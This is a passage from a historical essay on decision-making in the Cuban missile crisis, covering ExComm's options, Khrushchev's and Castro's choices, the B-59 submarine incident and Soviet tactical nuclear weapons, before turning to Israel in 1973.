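| Diplomacy without force | Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the United Nations, as a first step | McNamara: unlikely to work, and would almost rule out an attack later |
| Blockade and open surveillance | McNamara | Admiral Anderson: leaves the missiles already in Cuba and gives the Soviets time to finish them |
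| Strike on the missile sites only | Bundy, and Kennedy at first | The Chiefs: leaves aircraft that could bomb the United States |
| Strike on missiles, aircraft and air defenses | Taylor and General LeMay | Kennedy: a much larger operation, with more risk of a wider war |
| Strike, blockade and invasion | General Wheeler | Taylor: would tie down American forces that might be needed over Berlin |

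Kennedy had shown an interest in the small strike, and at the evening meeting McNamara acknowledged that nobody had prepared a plan limited to the missiles and warhead stores. He promised one, calling it "an easy job". In 1961 the Chiefs had answered a request for a smaller nuclear attack by pointing to the next year's war plan. Planners could prepare a smaller conventional raid in days, because it used ordinary aircraft and they could add or remove targets. Later in the meeting Taylor reported that the Chiefs would prefer no military action to the small strike. Kennedy told him not to let them "knock us out on this one".

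### How the blockade gained support

An attack was unlikely before Saturday 20 October, even if Kennedy had wanted one sooner. McNamara had said in the morning that the Air Force could strike within hours if absolutely essential, but by evening the plan was to photograph the island again, interpret the pictures, prepare target folders for the pilots, decide on Friday and strike on Saturday. Taylor saw no reason to hurry. Kennedy therefore had time to deliberate partly because he was patient and partly because the attack took time to prepare.

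At the evening meeting, McNamara said the group had not properly considered the consequences of any course of action. He wanted the State and Defense departments to write down the alternatives and what might follow from each, including their disagreements. He asked about a raid of 50 to 100 sorties, "How do we stop at that point?" Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said the Soviets could send new missiles six months after a raid, and that stopping them would take a blockade, which could mean sinking Soviet ships. He wondered aloud whether it would be better to "get it over with", and whether something like an incident at the American base in Guantánamo Bay could provide a pretext for war.

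George writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy took care not to let his own thoughts influence his advisers, and encouraged them to look for other options when the choice seemed to be between a strike and acquiescence. George wrote before historians had the tapes, which show that Kennedy announced his preference during the first meeting. Kennedy did more to widen the discussion after that meeting. He kept the small strike on the list against the Chiefs' advice and asked his advisers for their views on each alternative. He also spent most of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut, mainly to hide the crisis, while his advisers argued without him.

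McNamara developed the blockade that day. On the 18th he argued that it would "maintain the options", because if it failed Kennedy could still stop other cargoes, such as fuel, or order an air strike. Kennedy could not follow an air strike with a blockade in the same way, since the dead could not be brought back and the Soviets would probably have retaliated. Bundy still expected an invasion in the end. In a note dictated around midnight and quoted by History News Network, Kennedy described a limited blockade and said he was anxious to avoid declaring a state of war.

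Another possibility was to threaten Khrushchev privately before striking. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, tried to draft a letter demanding that Khrushchev remove the missiles or face military action. He thought every version was an ultimatum that no great power could accept, and the attempt turned him against an air strike altogether. Several others had favored a strike only because they hoped a warning would be enough, so the failure to draft an acceptable one weakened the case for a strike.

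When Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October, he and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, had the same photographs but saw the choice differently (Naftali and Zelikow 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). LeMay said that "we don't have any choice except direct military action". He thought a blockade would lead straight to war, with the missiles ready and the United States at a disadvantage, and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy thought a strike could trap him, because the Soviets might respond by seizing Berlin, which would leave him "only one alternative, which is to fire nuclear weapons". He acknowledged that they could also respond to a blockade of Cuba by blockading Berlin, and said, "I don't think we've got any satisfactory alternatives."

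LeMay replied that the Soviets would not retaliate if Washington stood firm, as it had in Lebanon in 1958. He and Kennedy disagreed about what Khrushchev would do if Americans killed Soviet soldiers, which reconnaissance photographs could not show.

On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, told Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade the next evening, but nobody had explained how it would remove the missiles already in Cuba. George calls this the critical gap in ExComm's planning. Some members expected to go directly from a failed blockade to an air strike, while others imagined many steps in between, and they never resolved this disagreement.

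### Khrushchev's choices

Khrushchev had more options in the spring of 1962 than Kennedy did in October. In April the Soviet leadership, the Presidium, approved a package of anti-aircraft missiles, coastal cruise missiles and a training mission of 650 troops for Cuba. Khrushchev added the nuclear missiles himself in May. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him they would cause a political explosion in the United States, and Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, openly opposed the plan. Morgan reports that Khrushchev did not consult his intelligence analysts. He also did not ask his assistant Oleg Troyanovsky, who had grown up in America and expected a hostile reaction.

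Several aides and Cuban officials suggested that Khrushchev send only conventional forces and announce a defense treaty, but he refused. He believed more strongly than his own analysts did that the United States would soon invade Cuba, and Morgan ranks defending the island as one of his two main motives. But more than 40,000 Soviet troops with modern weapons might have deterred an invasion without provoking Washington nearly as much. Khrushchev's other main motive was the strategic imbalance, which a conventional force could not have changed. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and Morgan thinks the Cuban missiles would have doubled or tripled the number of warheads that could reach it.

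Khrushchev also resented the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. He reasoned that if he had to live with hostile missiles on his border, Kennedy would accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. He didn't account for Kennedy's public warnings or fear of looking weak. Because he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles, he hadn't planned for Kennedy to find them early and demand their removal.

By 26 October, Khrushchev feared an invasion and a war that neither side could stop. In a letter to Kennedy that day, he compared the crisis to a rope with a knot in it. The harder the two men pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until nobody could untie it and it would have to be cut. He proposed to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, which would let him say that he had achieved his purpose.

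Just after sending the letter, Khrushchev saw a second way out in a translated column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had suggested a "face-saving agreement" to swap the missiles in Cuba for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev wrote again and added the Jupiters to his terms. Someone in the administration may have encouraged Lippmann, but this is unproven. American officials later supposed that other members of the Presidium had forced the second letter on Khrushchev, but Morgan says scholars are now sure that he wrote both.

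The extra hours gave Khrushchev a better option but also made an agreement harder to reach. Radio Moscow broadcast the new demand, so Kennedy could no longer treat it as a private suggestion.

### Saturday 27 October

ExComm was discussing the first letter on Saturday morning when the second arrived. Most members wanted to answer the first without addressing the Jupiters, because openly trading them would look like a concession to blackmail to the NATO allies. Kennedy kept returning to the trade. The Jupiters were obsolete, and he thought Khrushchev would settle sooner if he could present their removal as a success.

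Two incidents made the day much more dangerous. A U-2 on a routine air-sampling mission strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2, killing its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. Kennedy had said earlier that the United States would attack any site that shot down a U-2, but he now decided to wait. His advisers could not understand why Moscow would offer a deal and shoot down a plane on the same day. Nobody in Washington knew that a Soviet general in Cuba had authorized the shot against Khrushchev's orders.

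That afternoon the Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike by Monday, with an invasion a week later, unless there was clear evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. The blockade had kept the air strike available, as McNamara had promised, and it was now the next option. Kennedy was moving toward a strike but had not committed himself. As George says, we do not know whether he would have ordered it.

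On this day, the dwindling time to try milder options was a bigger problem than a shortage of ideas. Kennedy's earlier threat about the U-2s made the situation worse, just as his September warnings had. He was able to ignore the U-2 threat because he had not publicly announced that a reprisal would be automatic.

### The missiles in Turkey

The advisers agreed on a formal letter that promised not to invade Cuba and did not mention the Jupiter missiles. Kennedy ended the meeting at 7:45 that evening and asked a few advisers to stay. He told them he would also secretly promise to withdraw the Jupiters within four or five months. According to the National Security Archive, he insisted that the two governments treat this as an understanding and not present it as an open agreement.

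Robert Kennedy took the offer to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, the same night. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) records his warning that the military was demanding that American planes return fire, and that the government would have to agree. Robert Kennedy stressed that the president needed an answer within a day. He had good reason to make the danger sound as close as possible, so the cable is better evidence of what Khrushchev was told than of how close an attack was.

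Most of ExComm did not know about the offer, so they thought that night that either Khrushchev would have to accept less than he had publicly demanded or the United States would probably have to attack. Kennedy knew about the offer and may have had another option in reserve. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had told him that evening to prepare a fallback through the United Nations. Rusk dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University. On a further signal, Cordier would give it to U Thant, the acting secretary-general, who would propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey as if it were his own idea. Kennedy could then accept a UN request instead of a Soviet demand.

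The signal never came, because Khrushchev accepted first. The story depends on Rusk's memory about 25 years later, and having a statement ready does not prove that Kennedy would have used it. But the story fits Kennedy's arguments on the tape that day, and it suggests that he was still adding options when most people around him thought they were running out.

Khrushchev and the Presidium accepted the terms on Sunday morning. He had already offered to withdraw before the U-2 was shot down, but the loss of the plane and a letter in which Castro urged a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded made him more anxious to settle. The short deadline probably helped too, since it left him no time to bargain for better terms. Most importantly, he had an acceptable way out. Cuba would be safe from invasion, and the Jupiters would be removed, though he could not say so in public.

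Both governments were careful to keep the agreement secret. Robert Kennedy returned a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned Turkey, explaining that he preferred a spoken exchange to a written one, according to a summary by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Dobrynin (1962) told Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Kennedy confirmed the understanding on 30 October. *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an online collection, notes that the United States removed the missiles in the spring of 1963. For years afterwards, many people believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down before a firm president. Anyone who drew lessons from that version would have underestimated how much the settlement owed to an American concession.

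### Did time widen the options?

Kennedy later said that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he did not think the group would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". He was judging his own decision after it had turned out well, but the tapes give his view considerable support. On Tuesday morning he was certain that he would bomb the missile sites, and by Thursday midnight he was planning a blockade.

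McNamara had proposed the blockade by Tuesday evening, less than a day after Kennedy saw the photographs. Over the following days, the advisers came up with few entirely new options, but they had time to work out what the existing ones would involve and to discover that the air strike was worse than it had first seemed. At the start, Kennedy saw the blockade as an option only in the sense that someone had mentioned it. An adviser who has ten minutes may be able to list six options but recommend only the one with a finished plan.

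Time also allowed people to correct mistakes. Taylor and LeMay both told Kennedy that the Soviets could hide the missiles in the woods as soon as they had any warning, which was a strong argument for a surprise attack. The missiles were far too large to move into dense woods with all their equipment, but American officials took several more days to realize this. An early decision would have rested partly on this false belief, which made waiting look impossible.

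Officials could also return to options that Kennedy had dismissed. On 16 October Rusk's State Department suggested a message telling Castro that Moscow was using him, but Kennedy saw little value in it. Ten days later officials drafted a cable asking Brazil's ambassador in Havana to raise much the same point with Castro, according to Unredacted's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedys Secret Approach to Castro* (2012).

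Each day of delay made an air strike more dangerous. On 16 October McNamara had said he would strongly advise against one if he saw a warhead at a launcher that could fire it, and by the 19th analysts believed that two sites were already operational. Waiting nominally preserved the option of attacking but made it less attractive. LeMay and Anderson were right about that, though it counts against the delay only if a strike was ever a good idea.

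Washington lost some time before the crisis began. The first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. The next day, a small group led by Bundy suspended direct U-2 flights over the middle of the island, because the Chinese had just shot down a U-2 and another had strayed over the Soviet Union. The pause lasted five weeks. Morgan thinks discovering the missiles earlier would have left more room for diplomacy.

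Secrecy provided most of the remaining time to decide, because it delayed public pressure. Edwin Martin, the State Department's head of Latin American affairs, warned that Kennedy would have to act as soon as he made a public statement. On 16 October Kennedy guessed the secret would last two or three days, and McNamara thought about a week. The secret lasted until Kennedy's speech on the 22nd. If a newspaper had printed the story on the 17th, Kennedy might have had to choose while he still favored an air strike.

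Secrecy also limited Kennedy's options. He wanted only two of the State Department's Soviet specialists to know about the missiles, at least at first. When he met Gromyko on 18 October, he did not mention them, so he gave up a chance to negotiate before either government had taken a public position. Full consultation with the allies would have risked a leak. The week of secrecy gave Kennedy more time to compare military options than to explore diplomatic ones.

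A longer discussion was not always a more thorough one. The sociologist David Gibson studied how the participants talked, including their interruptions and silences. According to Morgan's summary of his work, the group could agree on the blockade only by no longer discussing some of its risks, including the risk of having to bomb operational missiles if it failed. Members also adjusted their arguments to what they knew Kennedy wanted. The same pressure to agree might have led to an air strike under a president who preferred one.

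Kennedy had taken six days to decide, but at the end of the crisis he gave Khrushchev one. Until the last weekend he had relied on what George calls a "try-and-see" approach, making a demand and waiting to see whether limited pressure was enough. George thinks the stronger threat was necessary because the blockade alone did not give Khrushchev enough reason to remove missiles that were already there. Giving both sides more time therefore does not always help. A short deadline can work if the other side already has an acceptable way out. If Khrushchev had seen no choice except humiliation or war, the same deadline could have been disastrous.

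### Other explanations for the peaceful ending

The simplest alternative explanation is that Khrushchev gave way because he was weaker. The United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach the United States. Its advantage around Cuba was greater still. The Air Force alone could fly more than 700 sorties a day, and the invasion plan called for a quarter of a million men. American superiority probably explains much of why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but it explains less of why Kennedy did not attack. Kennedy had the same advantage on 16 October, when he expected to bomb Cuba, and LeMay cited the Soviets' record of backing down as a reason to attack. Kennedy would also have had little reason to give up the Jupiters if superiority had been enough to make Khrushchev withdraw.

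Fear of retaliation explains Kennedy's restraint better. McNamara told him on the first evening that any direct attack would almost certainly lead to a Soviet military response somewhere. Taylor warned that even conventional bombers could hit Florida. By the 19th, Kennedy was describing how an air strike could lead to the loss of Berlin and then to nuclear war. He may have misjudged Khrushchev's purpose, because historians have largely abandoned the theory that the missiles were meant to gain leverage over Berlin. But his fear may still have been justified, since the Soviets might have retaliated there whatever their original aim.

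This fear is compatible with the argument about time. Kennedy had heard about the danger on Tuesday and kept preparing two kinds of air strike. The danger seems to have influenced him more as he worked through what would happen next. But new information also arrived during those days, including more missile sites and Gromyko's firmness over Berlin, so the tapes don't show how much of the change came from reflection and how much from the news.

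Luck also mattered. A Soviet general in Cuba could shoot down a plane without Moscow's permission, and an American pilot could stray into Soviet airspace at a dangerous moment. More careful deliberation in the White House would not have prevented either. Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography that Kennedy later put the chance of the Soviets going to war at "between one out of three and even". This is a friend's report of how dangerous the crisis had felt to Kennedy, though writers often quote it as a measurement. Nobody had calculated the figure, and nobody could check it against a single crisis that ended peacefully. It is therefore poor evidence of the actual odds, although it is good evidence that Kennedy was frightened.

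Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, had joined the debate and still held in 1969 that a strike confined to the missile sites was the only effective way to remove the missiles. He thought Kennedy had succeeded without one only through remarkable luck. Recent historians tend to think instead that both leaders were lucky to avoid a war even though Kennedy did not strike. Acheson's argument assumes that the Soviets would have accepted the deaths of their troops without a serious reply. The settlement shows that an air strike was not the only method that could work, although a single success may have been luck, as Acheson claimed.

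Acheson and the Chiefs had days to consider the blockade and kept their opinion, which is evidence that time alone does not change minds. A president with LeMay's views could have used the same six days to prepare a bigger attack. Kennedy, however, had looked for alternatives to large-scale war since at least the Berlin crisis. A few days were probably decisive for him because he was reluctant to begin with but had still been ready to bomb on the first morning.

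## Soviet commanders and Castro in the Cuban missile crisis

Soviet commanders and Castro saw fewer options than Kennedy and Khrushchev did. On the evening of 27 October, while Kennedy was preparing his secret offer on the missiles in Turkey, a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo surfaced among American destroyers in the Atlantic. Its captain could not reach Moscow and thought war might have begun. In Cuba, Soviet generals were expecting an invasion and had nuclear weapons that Washington had not detected. Castro had just urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons against the United States if the Americans invaded.

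### Aboard submarine B-59

Four diesel submarines left the Soviet Arctic for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Drent (2003) writes in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that the nuclear torpedo had a yield of 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that the American commanders at sea did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the four submarines, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, were also aboard. American ships and aircraft pursued B-59 for days, using a tactic called "hunt to exhaustion", in which they kept a submarine underwater until its batteries ran down and its air went bad.

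The fullest account of what followed is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the team that intercepted foreign radio signals. Orlov remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C, and up to 60°C in the engine compartment, with only the emergency lights working. He also recalled so much carbon dioxide in the air that officers on duty fainted one after another. Savitsky had been unable to reach the General Staff. According to Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, the crews knew of the crisis mainly from snatches of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned how close war had been only when they returned to base.

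McNamara had worried that a submarine captain might misunderstand the Americans, so he had the Navy prepare a signal. Destroyers would drop practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, and send a sonar code that meant "rise to surface". Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the captains. Peace News, a magazine, reports that B-59 did receive it before submerging on 25 October. Even a captain who knew the signal might have mistaken it for an attack. Sailors on at least one destroyer wrapped the charges in cardboard to make them sink further before exploding, which made the explosions much louder inside a submarine.

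Orlov says that after about four hours of this, the crew felt an explosion stronger than the others and thought it was the end. Savitsky sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, adding that they would die but would sink the enemy and not disgrace the navy. He then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface.

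Savitsky knew all along that he could surface. If there was no war, surfacing would only be a humiliation, but if war had begun, it would mean giving up his ship to an enemy who was already trying to sink it. To judge his least dangerous option, he needed to know whether war had begun, and he had no way to find out.

### What the witnesses disagree about

In his only known public account, given at a conference in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. He said an aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and fired its cannon. Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at it or past it. "That is war," Arkhipov said. He did not mention an order to arm the nuclear torpedo, or anything he himself had done.

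Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a third version in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. Peace News retells an account by Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*.

| Witness | Where he was | What alarmed Savitsky | Order about the nuclear torpedo | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
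| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Explosions while submerged, and no contact with Moscow | Make it ready | Savitsky calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Searchlights and gunfire after surfacing | None mentioned | Savitsky saw that the plane was firing past the boat |
| Ketov | On another submarine | American actions after surfacing | Prepare it, but the order never reached the torpedo officer | A signalman blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
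| Leonenko | Aboard B-59, below | Explosions while submerged, then flares and gunfire on the surface | Prepare it, on both occasions | Savitsky changed his mind the first time; Arkhipov stopped him the second time |

In Leonenko's version, Arkhipov was still on the conning tower when the American destroyer *Cony* flashed an apology for the aircraft's behavior, and he shouted down to stop the preparations. Gary Slaughter, the *Cony*'s signaller, also remembered sending an apology.

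American deck logs confirm that destroyers dropped practice charges and that B-59 surfaced that evening, but they cannot show what Savitsky said. The submarine commanders' own draft report, written in December 1962, does not mention any incident on B-59, but the omission is weak evidence that nothing happened. The National Security Archive thinks the commanders meant to keep the incident secret, and they had good reason to.

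Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, because he believed he was under attack. Leonenko and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, both support Orlov's account of the order given under water. Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence against them. He resented the press reports about the torpedo, which he saw as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces, yet he conceded that the captain might have dived and started to fight. It is much less certain whether Savitsky gave one such order or two, and whether the crew began to carry them out. All the detailed accounts came more than 30 years later, and the later witnesses could have read or heard the earlier accounts.

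Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky, but the evidence comes from men who were not on the conning tower with them. In a popular version of the story, Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov to fire, and Arkhipov refused. Orlov describes a consultation but does not mention a vote or a veto.

### Has the B-59 story been overstated?

In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko points out that the story of the submarine B-59 rests on contradictory oral history. He agrees with another historian that the chance of a nuclear war resulting from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Morgan, who generally considers the crisis a near miss, also concludes that B-59 was "not quite as close" to firing as people had thought.

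The rules for using the nuclear torpedo support the skeptics, though historians know them only from secondhand accounts. Drent compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. According to one, a captain could use the torpedo only on a special order from the minister of defense. The other describes looser spoken instructions that allowed its use if the Americans attacked. Drent finds these less credible, and the book presents them in imagined dialogue. He also warns that both books contain far-fetched stories.

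Once a torpedo had been made ready, a general nuclear war would still have required the crew to fire it without authority from Moscow, the torpedo to work, Kennedy to respond with nuclear weapons, and the fighting to spread. If each of those four steps had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and some were probably lower. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that Arkhipov had "saved the world", which treats every one of these steps as nearly certain.

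Still, a chance of even 1 percent would be alarming, since no one in Washington or Moscow knew it existed. The objection is mostly about what would have happened after a launch, and does much less to undermine the evidence that a captain with a nuclear weapon mistook a signal to surface for an attack. B-59 may not have been the only case. The abstract of *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) suggests that poor communications and broken equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

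### The tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba

Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, the Soviets had sent shorter-range nuclear weapons to Cuba for use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and 6 bombs for aircraft. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces on the island.

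Historians disagree about whether Pliyev ever had pre-delegated authority, meaning advance permission to use nuclear weapons without asking the head of government. On 8 September the Defense Ministry drafted an order that would have let him use the tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow, but the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, claimed in 1992 that commanders had received the same instructions orally before they left. The National Security Archive gives this claim some weight and notes that the United States had a very similar policy at the time. Radchenko thinks Pliyev probably had no such authority. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet nuclear command arrangements, treats the unsigned order as proof that he had none.

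Whatever Pliyev had heard before he left, Moscow tightened his instructions as soon as the crisis became public. Terse notes of the Soviet leadership's meeting on the night of 22 October, in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No 60* (1962), show that the leaders considered using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing while holding back the long-range missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. In a telegram that day, he took a more cautious line than the leaders had first considered, telling Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion together with the Cubans, but without the missile forces or any nuclear warheads.

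On 27 October, Malinovsky's (1962) *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* repeated the ban: "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. It listed missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, but not torpedoes. The submarines took their orders from the navy's main staff. The National Security Archive takes Malinovsky's concern as indirect evidence that commanders had thought they were free to use the weapons. That may be right, but a worried minister could also have repeated a rule that everyone already understood, and the word "confirm" fits that reading better.

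The ban depended on obedience. As far as historians know, the long-range missiles could not be fired without codes from Moscow, but the cruise missile warheads had no such safeguard, and Morgan writes that a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched one. The warheads were stored separately, which would have caused some delay, but General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of them, had moved some closer to the most remote units to save time if the order came. He later wrote that Soviet forces in Cuba were outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms and that "there was only one way we could repel a massive assault", which was with the nuclear weapons that Moscow had forbidden them to use.

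Soviet officers had already broken one of Khrushchev's orders on the day of the second telegram by shooting down the American U-2. The missile crew feared that the plane's photographs would guide the invasion. Pliyev was away from his headquarters, so his deputy approved the shot. Malinovsky later called it "too hasty" and punished nobody. Shooting down a spy plane is a much smaller step than using a nuclear weapon, but if American troops had been landing, officers considering a nuclear strike would have reasoned similarly and been under far greater pressure.

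### What American planners knew

American intelligence did not detect any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Officials assumed that the long-range missiles had warheads, because the missiles would have been useless without them, but did not assume the same of the shorter-range weapons. Analysts mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional type used in coastal defense. They did recognize the Luna, which could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. On 26 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of one and mentioned that it might mean there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Nobody followed this up. Morgan blames the Joint Chiefs in particular, who wanted to invade and left the possibility out of their advice.

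McNamara had also told the president that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" on the island, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). There were actually about 43,000 Soviet troops. Some of them had nuclear cruise missiles within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo Bay and could have destroyed the base within minutes.

Kennedy overlooked some options, and one he did consider, invading Cuba, was not what it seemed. His military advisers described it as a large conventional operation, but the landing force might have met nuclear weapons on the beaches. McNamara learned this only in 1992, at a conference in Havana, and it shocked him.

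### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated 26 October, Castro told Khrushchev that he expected an attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely a limited air attack on particular targets. He thought a full invasion was less likely but possible. He asked for nothing in the event of an air attack. But he thought that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, they would be dangerous enough to launch a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union next, and that Moscow must never let them. He wrote that the invasion would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever" and that "however harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

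Castro dictated the letter at the Soviet embassy. Morgan recounts that the ambassador, Alexander Alekseyev, was taken aback and asked whether Castro meant that the Soviets should launch first. Castro did not want to say so directly, but the letter is hard to read any other way. He wanted to strike because he was sure the other side was about to, which resembles the reasoning in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar.

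Castro also wrote that the Americans were "blocking any possibility of negotiation". Khrushchev offered Kennedy terms that same day, and Castro evidently did not know. Negotiation was open to Moscow, but Castro did not see it as an option, partly because Khrushchev had not told him about the offer.

Alekseyev's telegram warning of Castro's letter reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October, almost a day before the full text. *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book, quotes Khrushchev as recalling that he and his colleagues sat in silence when they heard Castro's message and "looked at one another for a long time". He later told Alekseyev that the telegram had influenced the decision to accept Kennedy's conditions. Castro had hoped to make Khrushchev stand firm, but his letter helped bring about a settlement he disliked.

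In their letters in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev and Castro (1962) saw Cuba's options differently. On 28 October Khrushchev asked Castro to be patient and not to give the Pentagon a pretext. He blamed the Cubans for shooting down the U-2, although a Soviet crew had done it. Castro replied that the danger of a surprise attack had left him no choice but to let his anti-aircraft crews fire, but he agreed to hold their fire during the negotiations.

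Khrushchev answered Castro's nuclear proposal on 30 October. He wrote that a first strike would start a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would burn first, and that communists struggled against imperialism "not in order to die". He left out Castro's condition that the Americans invade first, which made the proposal sound more reckless than it was. He also rejected the complaint that he had not consulted Castro before settling. Castro had insisted that an attack was only hours away, which gave Khrushchev a reason to decide without him. Khrushchev argued that Castro's alarming cables were a form of consultation, and that waiting for more would have wasted time while the Americans prepared to strike.

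### Isolation, orders and belief

Savitsky's problem was isolation. By most accounts, he changed his mind within minutes when someone near him was better informed or calmer, and a short message from Moscow saying there was no war might have prevented the incident. More time would not have helped him much, because each hour under water made the heat and the air worse.

Pliyev was aware of the nuclear option, and his staff thought it the only effective one, but his superiors had forbidden it. Moscow's orders made nuclear war less likely by taking an extreme option away from a commander who might have had minutes to decide. But they gave him no better way to defend his troops, so he would have had a strong reason to ask for permission or disobey. Pre-delegation would have made nuclear war more likely, because it allows a commander to act when he is cut off from his superiors, which is also when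 he is most likely to be mistaken.

Castro's case is harder to classify, because he was partly isolated too. But he could reach Khrushchev through the embassy, and he remained convinced that the Americans would invade sooner or later even after he heard about the settlement. In November he learned that Khrushchev had promised Washington to remove only the "offensive" weapons, and he wanted to keep the tactical warheads. He told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had them and should keep them, and he suggested to Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, that the Soviets hide them in caves.

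Mikoyan at first proposed to hand over all the remaining weapons once Cuban crews had learned to use them. After three weeks of talks, he decided that Moscow could not control Castro and that leaving him nuclear weapons was too dangerous. He told the Cubans that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had most likely invented, prohibited the transfer. Castro was still unpersuaded when the last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

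## Israel in 1973 and Russia in 2022 facing conventional defeat

Israel in October 1973 and Russia in the autumn of 2022 were losing ground, whereas Soviet generals in Cuba had expected to lose a conventional battle against an American invasion that never came. Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but leaders in Washington, Moscow and the Arab capitals believed that it did.

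Neither Israel in 1973 nor Russia in 2022 used nuclear weapons, although strategists often expect a nuclear state to use them first if its conventional forces are about to lose. NATO planned to do so in Europe for much of the Cold War, and the losing side does so in some simulated wars. Still, one Israeli minister probably wanted to prepare nuclear weapons for use, and American officials thought there was a serious chance that Russia would use them.

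### Israel's second day of war

Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian tanks entered the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. Colby, Cohen and colleagues write in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (2013) that Israel had six to nine plans for an offensive war and apparently none for a defensive one. Its commanders had counted on at least 48 hours' warning. By the next day, the Egyptians had about 850 tanks across the canal, and the Syrians had taken more than half the Golan and were a few kilometers from the Israeli towns below.

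Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, toured the fronts on 7 October and came back talking about the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel. That afternoon he reported to Prime Minister Golda Meir and her closest ministers. According to the official minutes described in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013), Dayan wanted to retreat to new lines on both fronts. Soldiers in canal outposts that the army could not reach would have to break out or surrender. He said the Arabs meant to conquer Israel and eliminate the Jews. Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, agreed, and Meir saw no reason why the Arabs would stop.

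Even then, the ministers saw more than one course. Tsoref found in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that Dayan was willing to accept a ceasefire that left the enemy armies where they stood. Meir thought the superpowers might impose such a ceasefire, but she considered it almost as bad as losing the war, because the United States would no longer see Israel as a strong ally worth supporting.

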